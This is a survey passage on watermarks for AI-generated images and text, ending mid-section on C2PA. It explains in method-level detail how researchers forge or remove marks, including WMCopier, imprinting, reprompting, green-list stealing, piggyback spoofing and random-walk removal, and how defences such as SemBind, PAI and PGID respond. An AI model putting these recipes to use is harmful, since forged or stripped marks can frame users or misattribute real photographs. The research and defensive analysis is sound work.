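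The provider adds a semantic watermark by hiding a secret pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. This pattern influences the whole picture, including the details of objects and their arrangement. Users don't notice, because many different pictures would have fitted their request equally well. To look for the watermark, the provider runs the generator backwards from the picture to estimate the starting noise. This inversion is possible because DDIM, a common way of running diffusion models, adds no new randomness after the start, so the provider can approximately undo each step.

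Gaussian Shading is one such watermark. To make a 512 × 512 pixel picture, a typical generator starts from 16,384 random numbers, about half positive and half negative. The provider repeats a 256-bit message 64 times, encrypts the result, and uses each encrypted bit to set the sign of one number. Encrypted bits look random, so the starting numbers still look random. To read the message, the provider recovers the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit.

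The vote makes the watermark very tolerant of errors. If only 60% of the recovered signs are right and the errors are independent, the vote still gets about 95% of the message right. With 52% of the signs right, it gets about 63%, or 160 of the 256 bits. That would pass the 153-bit threshold that Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) used in *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. This tolerance also helps a forger, who needs only a rough copy of the noise.

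Tree-Ring, an earlier semantic watermark, places concentric rings in the Fourier transform of the starting noise. Its detector measures how closely the recovered rings match the secret ones and calculates the probability that an unmarked picture would match as closely by chance. Tree-Ring shows only whether the mark is present, whereas the message in Gaussian Shading can identify the user who requested the picture. According to Dong and colleagues, no service had deployed a semantic watermark as of 2025.

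### Removal

Regeneration, which hides traces of editing, also removes most pixel watermarks. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four pixel watermarks: CIN, MBRS, TrustMark and Video Seal. After regeneration, the decoders read 56–60% of the bits correctly for three of them, close to the 50% expected by chance. For CIN, which makes strong and visible changes, they still read 86% correctly. The regenerated pictures had a PSNR of about 25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 14 brightness levels, and they contained invented details.

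In the same test, passing a picture through a generator's autoencoder left at least 99% of the watermark bits intact. That step alone is enough to make a real photograph look synthetic to some detectors.

Semantic watermarks resist regeneration better because the attack preserves the picture's layout, but they have other weaknesses. *Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) describes a reproduction of the original Tree-Ring tests in which rotation alone left the detector no better than guessing. It ranked a marked picture above an unmarked one 46% of the time, compared with 94% in the original study.

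In a more deliberate attack, described in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) inverted marked pictures, running them backwards through a public generator to estimate their starting noise. They then changed each picture slightly until inverting it gave something close to the same noise with every sign reversed. In tests on four target generators, 100 rounds of adjustment left no detectable Gaussian Shading marks. After 150 rounds, the detector found Tree-Ring in at most 14% of the pictures. The altered pictures had a PSNR of about 30 decibels.

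All these attacks alter the entire picture, but *Hide&Seek* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) masks only the pixels that matter most to the watermark and has a generative model fill them in. In the more elaborate version, a trained network ranks pixels by their effect on the picture's fine detail and content, and the generator fills in the most important ones last, after its small errors have accumulated. The attacker doesn't need the detector or any knowledge of the watermarking method. Chen and colleagues report that the attack erases marks more thoroughly than earlier methods and leaves better-looking pictures.

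### Forgery before AI

Forgery was already a concern in the 1990s, when publishers hoped to use invisible watermarks to prove that they owned a picture. Scott Craver and colleagues showed that a thief could produce the same proof. Suppose Alice adds her mark a to her original A and publishes P = A + a. Bob invents a mark b, subtracts it from the published picture, and presents the result as his own original:

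B = P − b

The published picture equals B + b, so it contains Bob's mark just as it contains Alice's. Alice can't settle the matter by producing her original, because it differs from Bob's by

A − B = b − a

Anyone who compares the two originals will therefore find Bob's mark in Alice's, which Bob has never seen, and Alice's mark in Bob's. Bob does this without removing Alice's mark or even knowing what it is. Craver and colleagues proposed to prevent this by calculating each mark from the original picture with a one-way function, so that Bob couldn't choose a mark first and then make an original to fit it.

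In 2000 Martin Kutter, Sviatoslav Voloshynovskiy and Alexander Herrigel described the copy attack, which copies an existing watermark to another picture. The attacker runs a noise filter over the marked picture and uses whatever the filter removes as an estimate of the mark. The attacker then adds this estimate to the new picture, making it stronger in busy textures, where it is harder to see, than in smooth areas. None of this requires the secret key. The estimate is rough, but a robust detector has to accept damaged marks, so it may accept this one too.

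### Forging a mark in the pixels

If a service adds the same pattern to every picture, a forger can find it by averaging many marked pictures and subtracting the average of many unmarked ones. This works for the same reason as estimating a camera's fingerprint. The method fails if the pattern changes with the picture's content, as it does in many newer watermarks.

WMCopier, an attack by Dong and colleagues, can also learn patterns that vary. The forger trains a diffusion model on about 5,000 pictures from the target service, without knowing how the watermark works. The model learns the watermark as part of how these pictures look. The forger then inverts an unmarked picture part of the way towards noise and lets the model restore it. The model rebuilds the fine detail in the style of its training pictures, including the watermark.

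Dong and colleagues inverted the picture only partway to noise, using 40 of 100 steps. They found that watermarks mostly disappear in the early steps and reappear in the matching steps back, so going further damages the picture without improving the forgery. They then applied small corrections to make the picture more typical of marked ones while keeping it close to the original.

The detectors for four watermarks with public code accepted 86–100% of the forgeries, depending on the watermark and the type of picture. The mean was 97%, compared with 11% for averaging and 94% for an older attack that requires the same pictures with and without the watermark. The detectors had a false-positive rate of 5%, which is far too high for a public tool. But for three of the four watermarks, at least 90% of the forged bits were correct on average, so many of the forgeries would probably pass a much stricter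 test.

Dong and colleagues also attacked a commercial system. They generated 5,000 pictures with Amazon's Titan image generator, using only ten different prompts, and planted its watermark in 400 other pictures, most of them real photographs. Amazon's public detector reported the watermark in 99–100% of the pictures in each group of 100, usually with the highest confidence level. Averaging had succeeded 28–42% of the time. They estimate that generating 20,000 pictures would cost about $800, so 5,000 would cost roughly $200.

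They reported the problem to Amazon and worked with the company on a fix. On 28 March 2025, Amazon released an update that it said made watermark detection more robust. The success rates were measured before the update, so they don't show how well the attack would work now.

One possible defence is to choose the message at random from a list, so that the forger's training pictures contain many different patterns. With 100 messages and 5,000 training pictures, the forger's success rate fell to 73–78%. It rose above 90% again with 20,000 pictures, so this defence mainly increases the number of pictures a forger needs.

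Souček and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, need only one marked picture. They trained a neural network to give photographs higher scores than copies of the same photographs with artificial waves, lines or noise added. The network never saw a real watermark. It learned from pairs of pictures, using the formula

Pr(x is the clean one) = e^R(x) / (e^R(x) + e^R(x′))

where R is the network's score, x is the original photograph and x′ is the altered copy. To attack a marked picture, the forger changes its pixels in small steps that raise the score. The result is an estimate of the unmarked picture, and the difference between the two is an estimate of the watermark. Keeping the cleaned picture erases the mark, and adding the difference to another picture plants it.

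The table shows how many message bits the decoders read correctly in forged pictures.

| Forgery method | Marked pictures needed | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 100 | 100% | 91% | 61% | 59% | 26.2 |
| Warfare, a network trained to add the mark | 1,000 | 93% | 50% | 53% | 74% | 39.6 |
| Regenerating a marked picture and planting what was lost | 1 | 100% | 83% | 59% | 75% | 26.6 |
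| Raising the network's score | 1 | 100% | 83% | 61% | 83% | 31.3 |

These percentages are the share of bits that were correct, not the share of forgeries accepted, and their meaning depends on the length of the message. An MBRS message has 256 bits, so getting 83% of them right by chance is practically impossible. TrustMark's 61% is much weaker evidence of a usable forgery.

Souček and colleagues attribute the difference to how the decoders work. Meta's Video Seal adapts its pattern to each picture, but its decoder largely ignores the picture and so accepts a pattern taken from another one. TrustMark's decoder seems to take the picture into account. This suggests training decoders to reject patterns taken from other pictures.

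Forgery became less successful when Souček and colleagues trained the network on the output of the four watermarking systems themselves. For MBRS, 67% of the bits were correct instead of 83%. The researchers think real watermarks are too similar to one another, so the network learned their particular features and missed the general difference between a clean picture and an altered one.

### Forging a mark in the starting noise

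Neither WMCopier nor the one-picture attack can forge a semantic watermark. When Dong and colleagues tried WMCopier on Tree-Ring, the detector accepted the forgeries about as often as unmarked pictures. But Müller and colleagues showed that a forger can use a different generator from the provider's to recover enough of the starting noise to forge a semantic watermark. Keeping the provider's generator secret was supposed to prevent this.

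In both attacks, the forger first takes one marked picture, such as an image a user has posted online, and inverts it with a public generator to recover the noise. In the reprompting attack, he then runs the generator forwards from that noise with a prompt of his own. The new picture can show anything he likes, but the watermark reappears when the provider inverts it.

The imprinting attack plants the mark in an existing picture, which may be a real photograph. The forger searches for a small change δ that minimises

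|invert(z + δ) − n|²

where z is the compressed form of the photograph in the public generator and n is the noise recovered from the marked picture. When this distance is small enough, inverting the altered photograph gives noise similar to that of the marked picture. Müller and colleagues illustrate the danger with a photograph of the moon landing, which the detector attributes to a user who had only asked for a picture of a diving cat.

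The two attacks lead to different false conclusions. Imprinting can make a real photograph appear AI-generated. Reprompting misleads people about who made a picture, so the user whose mark the forger copied may be blamed for one she never requested. The picture really is AI-generated, so a detector that reports only this is correct.

Müller and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public generator, to forge watermarks from four other generators. The percentages are the shares of forgeries the detector accepted, at false-positive rates of one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring.

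| Target generator | Gaussian Shading, imprinting | Gaussian Shading, reprompting | Tree-Ring, imprinting | Tree-Ring, reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| SDXL | 100% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 66% | 28% | 13% |

Whenever the detector accepted a Gaussian Shading forgery, it also matched the forgery to the correct victim among 100,000 users. Trying several prompts for each marked picture, and varying the noise without changing its signs, raised the reprompting rates to 88% for Gaussian Shading on FLUX.1 and 35% for Tree-Ring. The imprinted photographs had a PSNR of about 30 decibels, and the attack could visibly distort small faces and text unless it excluded those areas.

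Similarity between autoencoders may explain why one generator can recover another's noise. Müller and colleagues found that the attacks worked best when the two generators' autoencoders compressed pictures in similar ways. Two generators with the same general design as Stable Diffusion were good substitutes for it, even though they were trained from scratch on other pictures. FLUX.1 has a different design and a different autoencoder, which probably explains why it resisted the attacks better.

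In tests by Zhu and colleagues, imprinting took almost 20 minutes per picture, while their own attack, Plug-and-Plant (PnP), took between 4 and 29 seconds. PnP uses models that sharpen or restore pictures by regenerating them. The forger starts such a model from the stolen noise instead of fresh noise, using the photograph as a guide. The result resembles the photograph and contains the watermark.

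On SDXL, the Gaussian Shading detector accepted 99–100% of these forgeries. On PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1, it accepted 61–100%, depending on the restoration model and the type of picture. The best model for planting watermarks was CtrlRegen, which its developers had built to remove them. It preserved more of the watermark than models designed for sharpening, but its pictures looked worse.

For a course project at Northern University Bangladesh, Tamim and colleagues repeated the reprompting attack on Tree-Ring with SDXL as the target. Each forgery took about five and a half minutes on free online hardware. The detector accepted five of six forgeries, all six genuine marked pictures and none of six unmarked ones. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and all the pictures used the same secret key. We can therefore conclude little from this experiment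 about how reliable the attack is, but it confirms that people outside the original team can carry it out cheaply.

Other semantic watermarks vary widely in how easy they are to forge. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, tried imprinting on six of them, again with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the forger's generator. When the provider used the same generator, every forgery succeeded after 100 rounds of adjustment. When the provider used FLUX.1, forgeries still succeeded 88% of the time for Gaussian Shading and 79% for TAG, the two watermarks that store a message in the signs or sizes of the noise. For the four that place a pattern in the Fourier transform, including Tree-Ring, the success rate was between 0% and 14%, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

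A provider can't rely on the difference between its generator and a forger's to keep protecting its watermark. When Lee and colleagues gave the forger the newer Stable Diffusion 3, forgeries of marks from Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded 97% of the time for Tree-Ring and 99% for Gaussian Shading. They think this is because the newer generator's compressed images preserve more detail.

### Could a provider recognise a forgery?

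Müller and colleagues found that the simplest defence against forgery, requiring a closer match, did not work at any threshold. Forged marks were often as strong as genuine marks in pictures that had been compressed or had noise added, so a detector strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject many genuine pictures after ordinary handling.

Dong and colleagues found a similar problem with pixel watermarks. Their forged marks were usually more fragile than genuine ones, so a provider could test a suspect picture by adding noise and checking whether the mark survived. But this test could not distinguish forgeries from genuine pictures that already had a little noise.

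The strength of a semantic watermark's match gives some indication of whether the watermark is forged. In Tamim and colleagues' experiment, an unmarked picture had a 0.00002 chance of matching as closely as a typical forgery, and less than a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of matching as closely as a typical genuine picture. The detector accepted any picture for which this chance was below 0.026, so it accepted both without distinguishing them. The one forgery it rejected had a match no different from an unmarked picture's.

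Lee and colleagues offer an explanation for this gap. They treat the forger as someone trying to reconstruct the starting noise from limited information, and derive a lower bound on his error:

D_min(R) ≥ D_irr + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I))

R is how much information the forger has about the noise, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the information he loses by using a different generator. As R grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but D_irr, which measures how differently the two generators interpret the same picture, does not. If the model is right, a forger with the wrong generator can't get rid of the error by computing for longer.

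This error doesn't prevent forgery. Lee and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the original starting noise and the noise recovered from a picture. For Gaussian Shading on SDXL, it was 0.43 for genuine pictures and 1.24 for forgeries, while two unrelated noise patterns would differ by about 2. If the noise follows a normal distribution, these figures imply that about 79% of the recovered noise values have the correct sign in genuine pictures and 62% in forgeries. A majority vote over 64 copies of each message bit would still recover about 98% of the message from a forgery. The forged noise is therefore close enough to the original to pass the watermark test, but different enough for a separate test to detect.

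Lee and colleagues built such a test, which compares the direction of the recovered noise with that of the original. When the forger used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the target was a different generator, the test ranked a random reprompted forgery as more distorted than a random genuine picture nearly 100% of the time for most watermarks. When the forger and the target used the same generator, it still did so 92–98% of the time.

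These results are promising, but the test has practical limits. To run it, the provider must have stored the starting noise of the picture that the forger copied, or be able to recreate it. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that heavy distortion can make a genuine picture resemble a forgery. The forgers in their experiments tried to fool only the watermark detector. In image forensics, attackers adapted after analysts published a test for the traces of an attack, and a forger could likewise try to reduce the error that this test measures.

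### What the forger needs

| Attack | Location of the mark | Marked pictures | Other requirements | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Pixels | 100 with the same message | Unmarked pictures | 59–100% of bits correct |
| WMCopier | Pixels | About 5,000 | Hardware to train a diffusion model | 86–100% accepted; 99–100% on Amazon's detector |
| One-picture attack | Pixels | 1 | A scoring network, trained once | 61–100% of bits correct |
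| Reprompting | Starting noise | 1 | A public generator | 13–99.5% accepted |
| Imprinting | Starting noise | 1 | A public generator and up to 20 minutes per picture | 28–100% accepted |
| PnP | Starting noise | 1 | A public generator and a restoration model | 61–100% accepted, for Gaussian Shading |

The results aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different watermarks, generators and false-positive rates. But none of these attacks requires the secret key, the provider's generator or access to the detector.

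Without the detector, however, a forger can't check whether a forgery has worked. Dong and colleagues chose Amazon's system partly because it had a public detector. They couldn't test an attack on SynthID because Google's detector wasn't public at the time. OpenAI's public verification tool, which checks for SynthID, would now let a forger test forgeries. These experiments don't show whether SynthID would resist such an attack.

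An attacker can sometimes get a genuine watermark, without forging one, onto a real photograph by making a trivial edit with an AI tool that watermarks all its output.

### Forging a mark in text

A common text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and makes the language model choose green ones more often. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, give or take 7, so 140 would be strong evidence of the watermark. A forger can collect text from the service and note which words follow others more often than in ordinary writing, since these are probably green. He can then favour them to plant the mark in his own text, or avoid them to remove it. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev did both, with an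 average success rate above 80%, for less than $50 in queries. A cruder forger can skip the statistics and change a few words in a marked text, for example by inserting "not" into medical advice. The detector will still attribute the text to the service because it tolerates small edits.

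## Can one watermark resist both removal and forgery?

A single watermark probably can't completely resist both removal and forgery, although some recent designs do well against both in their developers' own tests. The two aims conflict because a mark that survives many edits to a text or picture also survives edits that change the meaning, so an attacker can alter marked content and keep the mark.

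Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, demonstrated this on a short biography of Alan Turing that a language model had written with a green-word watermark. They moved his birth from 1912 to 1950 and his death from 1954 to 1994, made him American instead of British, and turned his work on chemistry into work on musicology. The detector gave the text a z-score of 5.98 both before and after the changes. (The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green words exceeds what chance would give.)

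A few changes hardly affect detection, as a rough calculation shows. A 200-word text with 140 green words instead of the expected 100 has a z-score of about 5.7. A typical threshold is 4, which requires about 128 green words. If the green list depends on one preceding word, replacing a word gives both that word and the next one a new random colour, which removes 0.4 green words on average. A forger who reverses the meaning by replacing three words therefore loses about one green word. Someone trying to remove the mark by replacing scattered words at random would need to change about 30. The provider could block the forgery by raising the threshold until three replacements broke the mark, but then anyone could remove the mark with equally few changes.

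Pang and colleagues define a robust watermark as one that the detector will very probably still find in any text within a certain number of edits of the marked one. Those texts include some with the opposite meaning, so an attacker who has just one marked text can change what it says and keep the mark. Pang and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing. When they had GPT-4 make marked texts inaccurate by changing fewer than three words, 94% of the results still passed the detection threshold. They read 100 of these and found that 92 were fluent and had inaccurate or opposite content. In another test, they inserted offensive words into texts marked by three different methods. For the median text, the inserted words could exceed 20% of the text's length before the detector stopped finding the mark.

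The detector correctly indicates that most of the words came from the model, but it is wrong to conclude that the model produced the claim now in the text.

### Why a patient attacker can remove the mark

Robustness also has a limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without significantly reducing quality. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

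The first is that the attacker can judge quality, that is, whether a changed output answers the prompt as well as the original did. The second is that he can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a chain of such changes can lead from any good output to any other. The changes don't have to preserve meaning. For example, a student who wants to hand in an AI-written essay can use any essay that would earn the same grade, not just a paraphrase of the original.

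The attack is a random walk through good outputs:

1. Start with the marked output y and its quality Q(x, y) as a response to the prompt x.
2. Make a small random change, for example by letting a weaker language model replace a few words.
3. Keep the changed version y′ if Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y). Otherwise discard it and try another change.
4. Repeat until the result no longer depends on where the walk started.

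These steps don't depend on the provider's secret key, so after a long enough walk, the output is about as unlikely to contain the mark as a text written without the model. If the detector wrongly flags at most one unmarked text in 1,000, it will flag the attacker's text about as rarely. The basic theorem guarantees success only about half the time, because it covers only marked outputs of at least median quality. Under a stronger version of the second assumption, the attacker almost always succeeds.

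The first assumption is easy to accept, since judging an essay is usually no harder than writing one. The second is more doubtful. If a prompt has only one good answer, small changes can't lead to another, but then the provider has no freedom to add a watermark either. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argue more generally that a provider needs a large set of good outputs to choose from to add a watermark. Their argument shows that other good outputs exist, but not that small changes lead from one to another. Changing one line of a computer program, for instance, may break it unless several other lines change too. The proof also doesn't establish how long the walk would have to be for a real model.

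Fairly simple tools were enough in practice. In the experiments, a much weaker model suggested changes to Llama 2's 200-token continuations of news articles, and another model judged quality. The attack lowered the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-word watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a version designed to withstand editing, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a third method. GPT-4 then compared the texts before and after, on a scale from −1 (the original is much better) to +1. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, counting only texts from which the attack had removed the mark. GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama 2's continuations to the weaker model's own in all 40 comparisons, so the weaker model couldn't have written such texts alone.

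The same method removed two image watermarks by repeatedly redrawing small squares of each picture. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues call those results preliminary because the redrawing model was not much weaker than the model that generated the pictures.

They expect better AI to help the attacker, because a stronger model judges quality more accurately and can follow more complicated prompts. In a thought experiment, the attacker adds arbitrary conditions to a prompt until only one good answer meets them all, so the model can't vary its answer to embed a mark.

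The theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits. A weak mark can help developers keep AI text out of training data, and it makes cheating less convenient. The theorem also doesn't cover forgery, so a mark that anyone can remove might still be hard to forge.

### More keys and public detectors

A provider can make its green list harder to steal by switching among several secret keys. In tests by Pang and colleagues, a forger who had collected 2.2 million tokens of watermarked text succeeded 91% of the time against one key, 13% against three, and almost never against more than seven.

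But the extra keys help an attacker trying to remove the mark. The attacker asks the model to continue the same sentence many times and counts the next words it produces. Each key favours different words, so the preferences tend to cancel out, and the counts approach the probabilities of an unmarked model. The attacker picks a word according to those counts, adds it to the sentence and repeats. This removed the mark 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% with more than seven. No number of keys stopped both attacks, so Pang and colleagues recommend limiting how many requests each user can make.

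A public detector helps attackers both remove and plant watermarks. If half the vocabulary is green and the attacker has five plausible candidates for the next word, the chance that at least one isn't green is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. To remove a mark, he submits the text with different candidates and favours those that lower the detector's score. To plant one, he writes with his own model and favours candidates that raise the score. With a detector that reported its confidence, removal worked for 96–100% of texts and planting for 85–98%, depending on the watermark. Each word took about two or three queries, so a 200-word text would need roughly 300 to 600.

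Pang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the detector's score. The detector computes the noise from the submitted text and a secret key, so the same text always gets the same noise, and an attacker can't average it away by querying the detector again. For the green-word watermark, this reduced successful planting from 98% to zero and the detector's accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.2%. But the forger in this test hadn't adapted to the noise. They acknowledge that a forger could replace several words at a time to produce larger changes in the score, though this would take many more queries. The noise does much less against removal, because even choosing words almost at random weakens the watermark.

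An attacker can learn even from a detector that outputs only yes or no by starting with a text close to the threshold, where one change can flip the output.

### Tying the mark to the content

If a watermark were tied to one particular picture, copying it to another would be useless, provided the detector rejected it there. In tests by Souček and colleagues, Video Seal's decoder failed to reject copied marks.

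*SemBind* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the detector for a semantic watermark check the picture's content as well. It trains a network to summarise each picture as a 1,024-bit code, which is similar for pictures from the same prompt and unrelated for pictures from different prompts. Before making the requested picture, the provider generates a spare one from the same prompt and computes its code. The provider then uses that code to flip some of the signs in the watermarked starting noise, in an order that depends on a secret key. The detector computes the suspect picture's code and uses it to flip the signs back. If a forger has moved the noise to a picture of something else, the codes don't match, so the detector flips the wrong signs and scrambles the watermark.

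How well this works depends on how different the codes are. For ordinary photo captions, codes from the same prompt differed in 73 bits on average and codes from different prompts in 509, close to the 512 expected by chance. For prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, codes from different prompts differed in only 429 bits, so about 58% of the signs would still be right. Gaussian Shading's majority vote can recover much of a message from that, which may be why reprompting still succeeded 60% of the time on those prompts, compared with 6% on the captions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to their training data, 88% of which came from captions.

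The defence makes genuine marks somewhat more fragile. For PRC, a watermark based on an error-correcting code, it lowered average detection in the Stable Diffusion pictures after ordinary processing from 99.5% to 94%. For median filtering alone, it lowered detection from 97% to 83%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues didn't test deliberate removal.

They did test two attacks on the defence itself. In one, the attacker trained his own copy of the network on the same data, but its codes matched the provider's no better than chance. In the other, he pasted a harmless picture over a forbidden one to imitate the harmless picture's code. This worked only when the harmless picture covered about 90% of the image's width and height. Neither attack resembles the edit to Turing's biography. The network learned to ignore cropping, blurring and changes of colour, so it would probably also ignore a small change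 that leaves the general subject the same, such as a different face in a crowd.

### Separating the two attacks

Most detectors reduce the evidence to one score, which removal lowers and forgery raises. Raising the detection threshold makes forgery harder but removal easier, and the provider doesn't know which attack to expect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection*, found this trade-off in existing watermarks. Gaussian Shading gave the right answer about ownership for 99.9% of pictures after removal attacks, but for only 16% of forgeries. Stable Signature, a watermark built into the generator's decoder, was right for 44% of pictures after removal attacks and 99.9% of forgeries, though it was tested against fewer kinds of attack.

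The watermarking system PAI gives each user a secret key that helps determine the starting noise and slightly shifts the emerging picture during the first five of 50 generation steps. To check a picture, the provider runs the process backwards with the user's key and compares the recovered noise with the noise the key should have produced. PAI measures both the total size and the pattern of the errors. Removal and forgery push the errors in different directions, so PAI can distinguish them even when the totals are similar.

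PAI tests whether the holder of a particular key made the picture, which is a narrower question than the one a public AI detector addresses. Someone who comes across the picture online has no key to submit. PAI also doesn't reject a picture whose meaning has changed. After face swaps, it still identified the owner every time, and a separate test recognised the alteration with 85% accuracy. In the remaining cases the piggyback attack succeeded, because PAI confirmed the owner and the separate test missed the new face.

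*PGID* (Duong, Lei and Lau, 2026) keeps the watermark as it is and changes how the provider reads it. Imprinting plants or removes a mark by adding a small disturbance to the picture, which PGID treats as noise. PGID runs the generator a few steps backwards and then slightly more steps forwards, repeating this in increasingly long cycles. The extra forward steps clean the picture a little each time. The provider then recovers the starting noise as usual.

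The provider has to choose between two settings. If the ordinary test finds no mark but she suspects theft, she uses the gentle setting to look for a removed mark. If the test finds a mark on a suspicious picture, she uses the stronger setting to check whether it was forged. The stronger setting also erased up to 7% of genuine marks, depending on the watermark, in pictures that nobody had attacked. A check takes 6 to 12 seconds instead of 2, which is fast enough for occasional disputes.

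The table compares the three defences, each tested by its own developers. The SemBind and PGID figures are for Gaussian Shading, and the imprinting figures are after 150 rounds of adjustment.

| Defence | Against removal | Against forgery | Attacks designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemBind | No test of deliberate removal | Imprinting: accepted forgeries fell from 100% to 5–10%. Reprompting: from 99–100% to 6–60% | Two, both largely unsuccessful |
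| PAI | Right about ownership 99% of the time | Right about ownership 96% of the time | Three, all unsuccessful |
| PGID | Detected marks rose from 0% to 100% | Imprinting: accepted forgeries fell from 100% to 0–14% | None |

PGID's results are the most impressive but the least tested. The attackers didn't know about PGID, and an attacker who did could look for a disturbance that survives the cleaning. Duong and colleagues say PGID can't protect against attacks that add no disturbance, such as regenerating the whole picture. Reprompting makes a new picture from the stolen noise, so PGID probably can't protect against it either.

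PAI has the best evidence of resisting both removal and forgery. In one experiment, an attacker with full access to the generator searched for a false key that would pass. In another, the attacker altered images to fool the test that distinguishes removal from forgery. Both attacks failed. These experiments are stronger than those most watermarks have faced, but PAI's designers chose the attacks themselves.

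### Marks that only a key holder can make

Nearly all these watermarks already use a secret key. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker may know how a watermark works but not its key. Without the key, he can't make a new mark, but he may still be able to copy an existing one. With PRC, for example, no practical test can distinguish marked noise from ordinary noise without the key, even with many samples. Yet a forger can copy the mark without recognising or understanding it. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried the known forgery attacks on unprotected PRC, imprinting succeeded every time after 150 rounds, and reprompting succeeded 93–95% of the time when the forger used the provider's generator.

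A digital signature is valid only for the exact content that the provider signed, so a forger can't reuse it on other content. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The public key can't be used to sign, so a public detector doesn't help a forger.

In 2023 Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues proposed hiding such a signature in the wording of a text. The model writes an opening passage, which the provider signs. The model then continues in short stretches, rewriting each one until its hash, a code computed from its characters, matches the next bit of the signature. Each bit has two possible values, so a stretch takes two attempts on average. If a forger copies the later stretches into another text, the signature no longer matches the opening.

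These marks are not robust. Changing one word in the signed passage invalidates the signature, so removing it takes almost no effort, and honest editing can remove it by accident. Pang and colleagues suggest using a fragile signature together with a robust watermark. If both are intact, the provider's model produced exactly this text. If only the watermark remains, the text probably came from the model, but someone may have changed it since, or the watermark may be forged. The reader would at least know not to attribute every word to the model. If neither remains, the reader learns very little, because an attacker may have removed both.

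### What Google has published about SynthID

*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system, which marks a picture after a generator has finished it and so works with any generator. But the marking must meet strict limits on how much it affects quality and how long it takes. Google can also vary the hidden message to suit different models, users and purposes. The paper allows the detector to abstain, and discusses using the watermark alongside C2PA records and reverse image search.

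Google benchmarks SynthID against a wide range of attacks and ranks them by how it deploys the system, particularly what information is public or could reasonably be extracted by an attacker. OpenAI's verification tool and Google's Gemini chatbot now let the public check pictures for SynthID. Attacks that depend on repeated queries should therefore have moved up the ranking, which makes limits on the number of checks as important as the design of the watermark.

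*MarkNull* (2026) reports an outside test of whether Google's SynthID watermark can be removed. Google hasn't released its official detection code, so the test used Gemini to check 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator after several attacks. SynthID withstood one attack but failed badly under more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are enough to show that removal is possible, but too few to measure precisely how often it works. The test didn't include forgery, which would be the greater danger to someone defending a real photograph.

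## Do signed provenance records escape the problem?

Signed provenance records escape the problem only in part. A forger can't reuse a digital signature on another picture, though they can often reuse a watermark. Attackers instead remove the whole record, attach a different one, or get a genuine camera or editing program to sign something misleading.

### One photograph's record

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a crowd with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera creates a manifest in four steps:

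1. It lists assertions about the picture, such as the camera model, the time, and the fact that a camera captured it.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image data, h = H(image), and adds this short code to the assertions. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same code.
3. It signs the assertions and the hash with a private key k, which gives the signature s = Sign(k, assertions, h).
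4. It stores the assertions, hash and signature in the file, together with a certificate.

The certificate contains the public key used to check the signature. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies signers' identities, has signed the certificate to confirm whose key it is.

At the newspaper, an editor crops the photograph and brightens it. This changes the image data, so its hash no longer matches the one the camera signed. If the editing program supports C2PA, it writes a second manifest with a new hash and a list of the edits, signs that manifest with its own key, and keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history.

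A reader can then submit the published picture to a checking tool. As Young and colleagues describe the process, the tool looks for a manifest, verifies the signature, and confirms that the signer has a valid certificate and is on a list of trusted signers. It then hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. It should also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

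If every check succeeds, the reader knows that someone or something with access to the signer's private key signed these assertions about this exact image data, and that neither the assertions nor the data have changed since. The assertions may still be false, and the signer may not have meant to make them, because a thief could have used the key or a software flaw could have triggered the signature. An older C2PA specification describes its trust model mainly as a way for people and organisations to make claims about files. It adds attestation, in which a device also supplies evidence of what software it is running.

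Exact hashes often fail in ordinary use because the hash stops matching when a website recompresses the photograph, even if the two versions look identical. C2PA therefore also allows looser links, called soft bindings, which use a watermark or a perceptual hash to connect a picture to its manifest. Soft bindings survive more processing but are easier to forge.

### Removing or replacing the record

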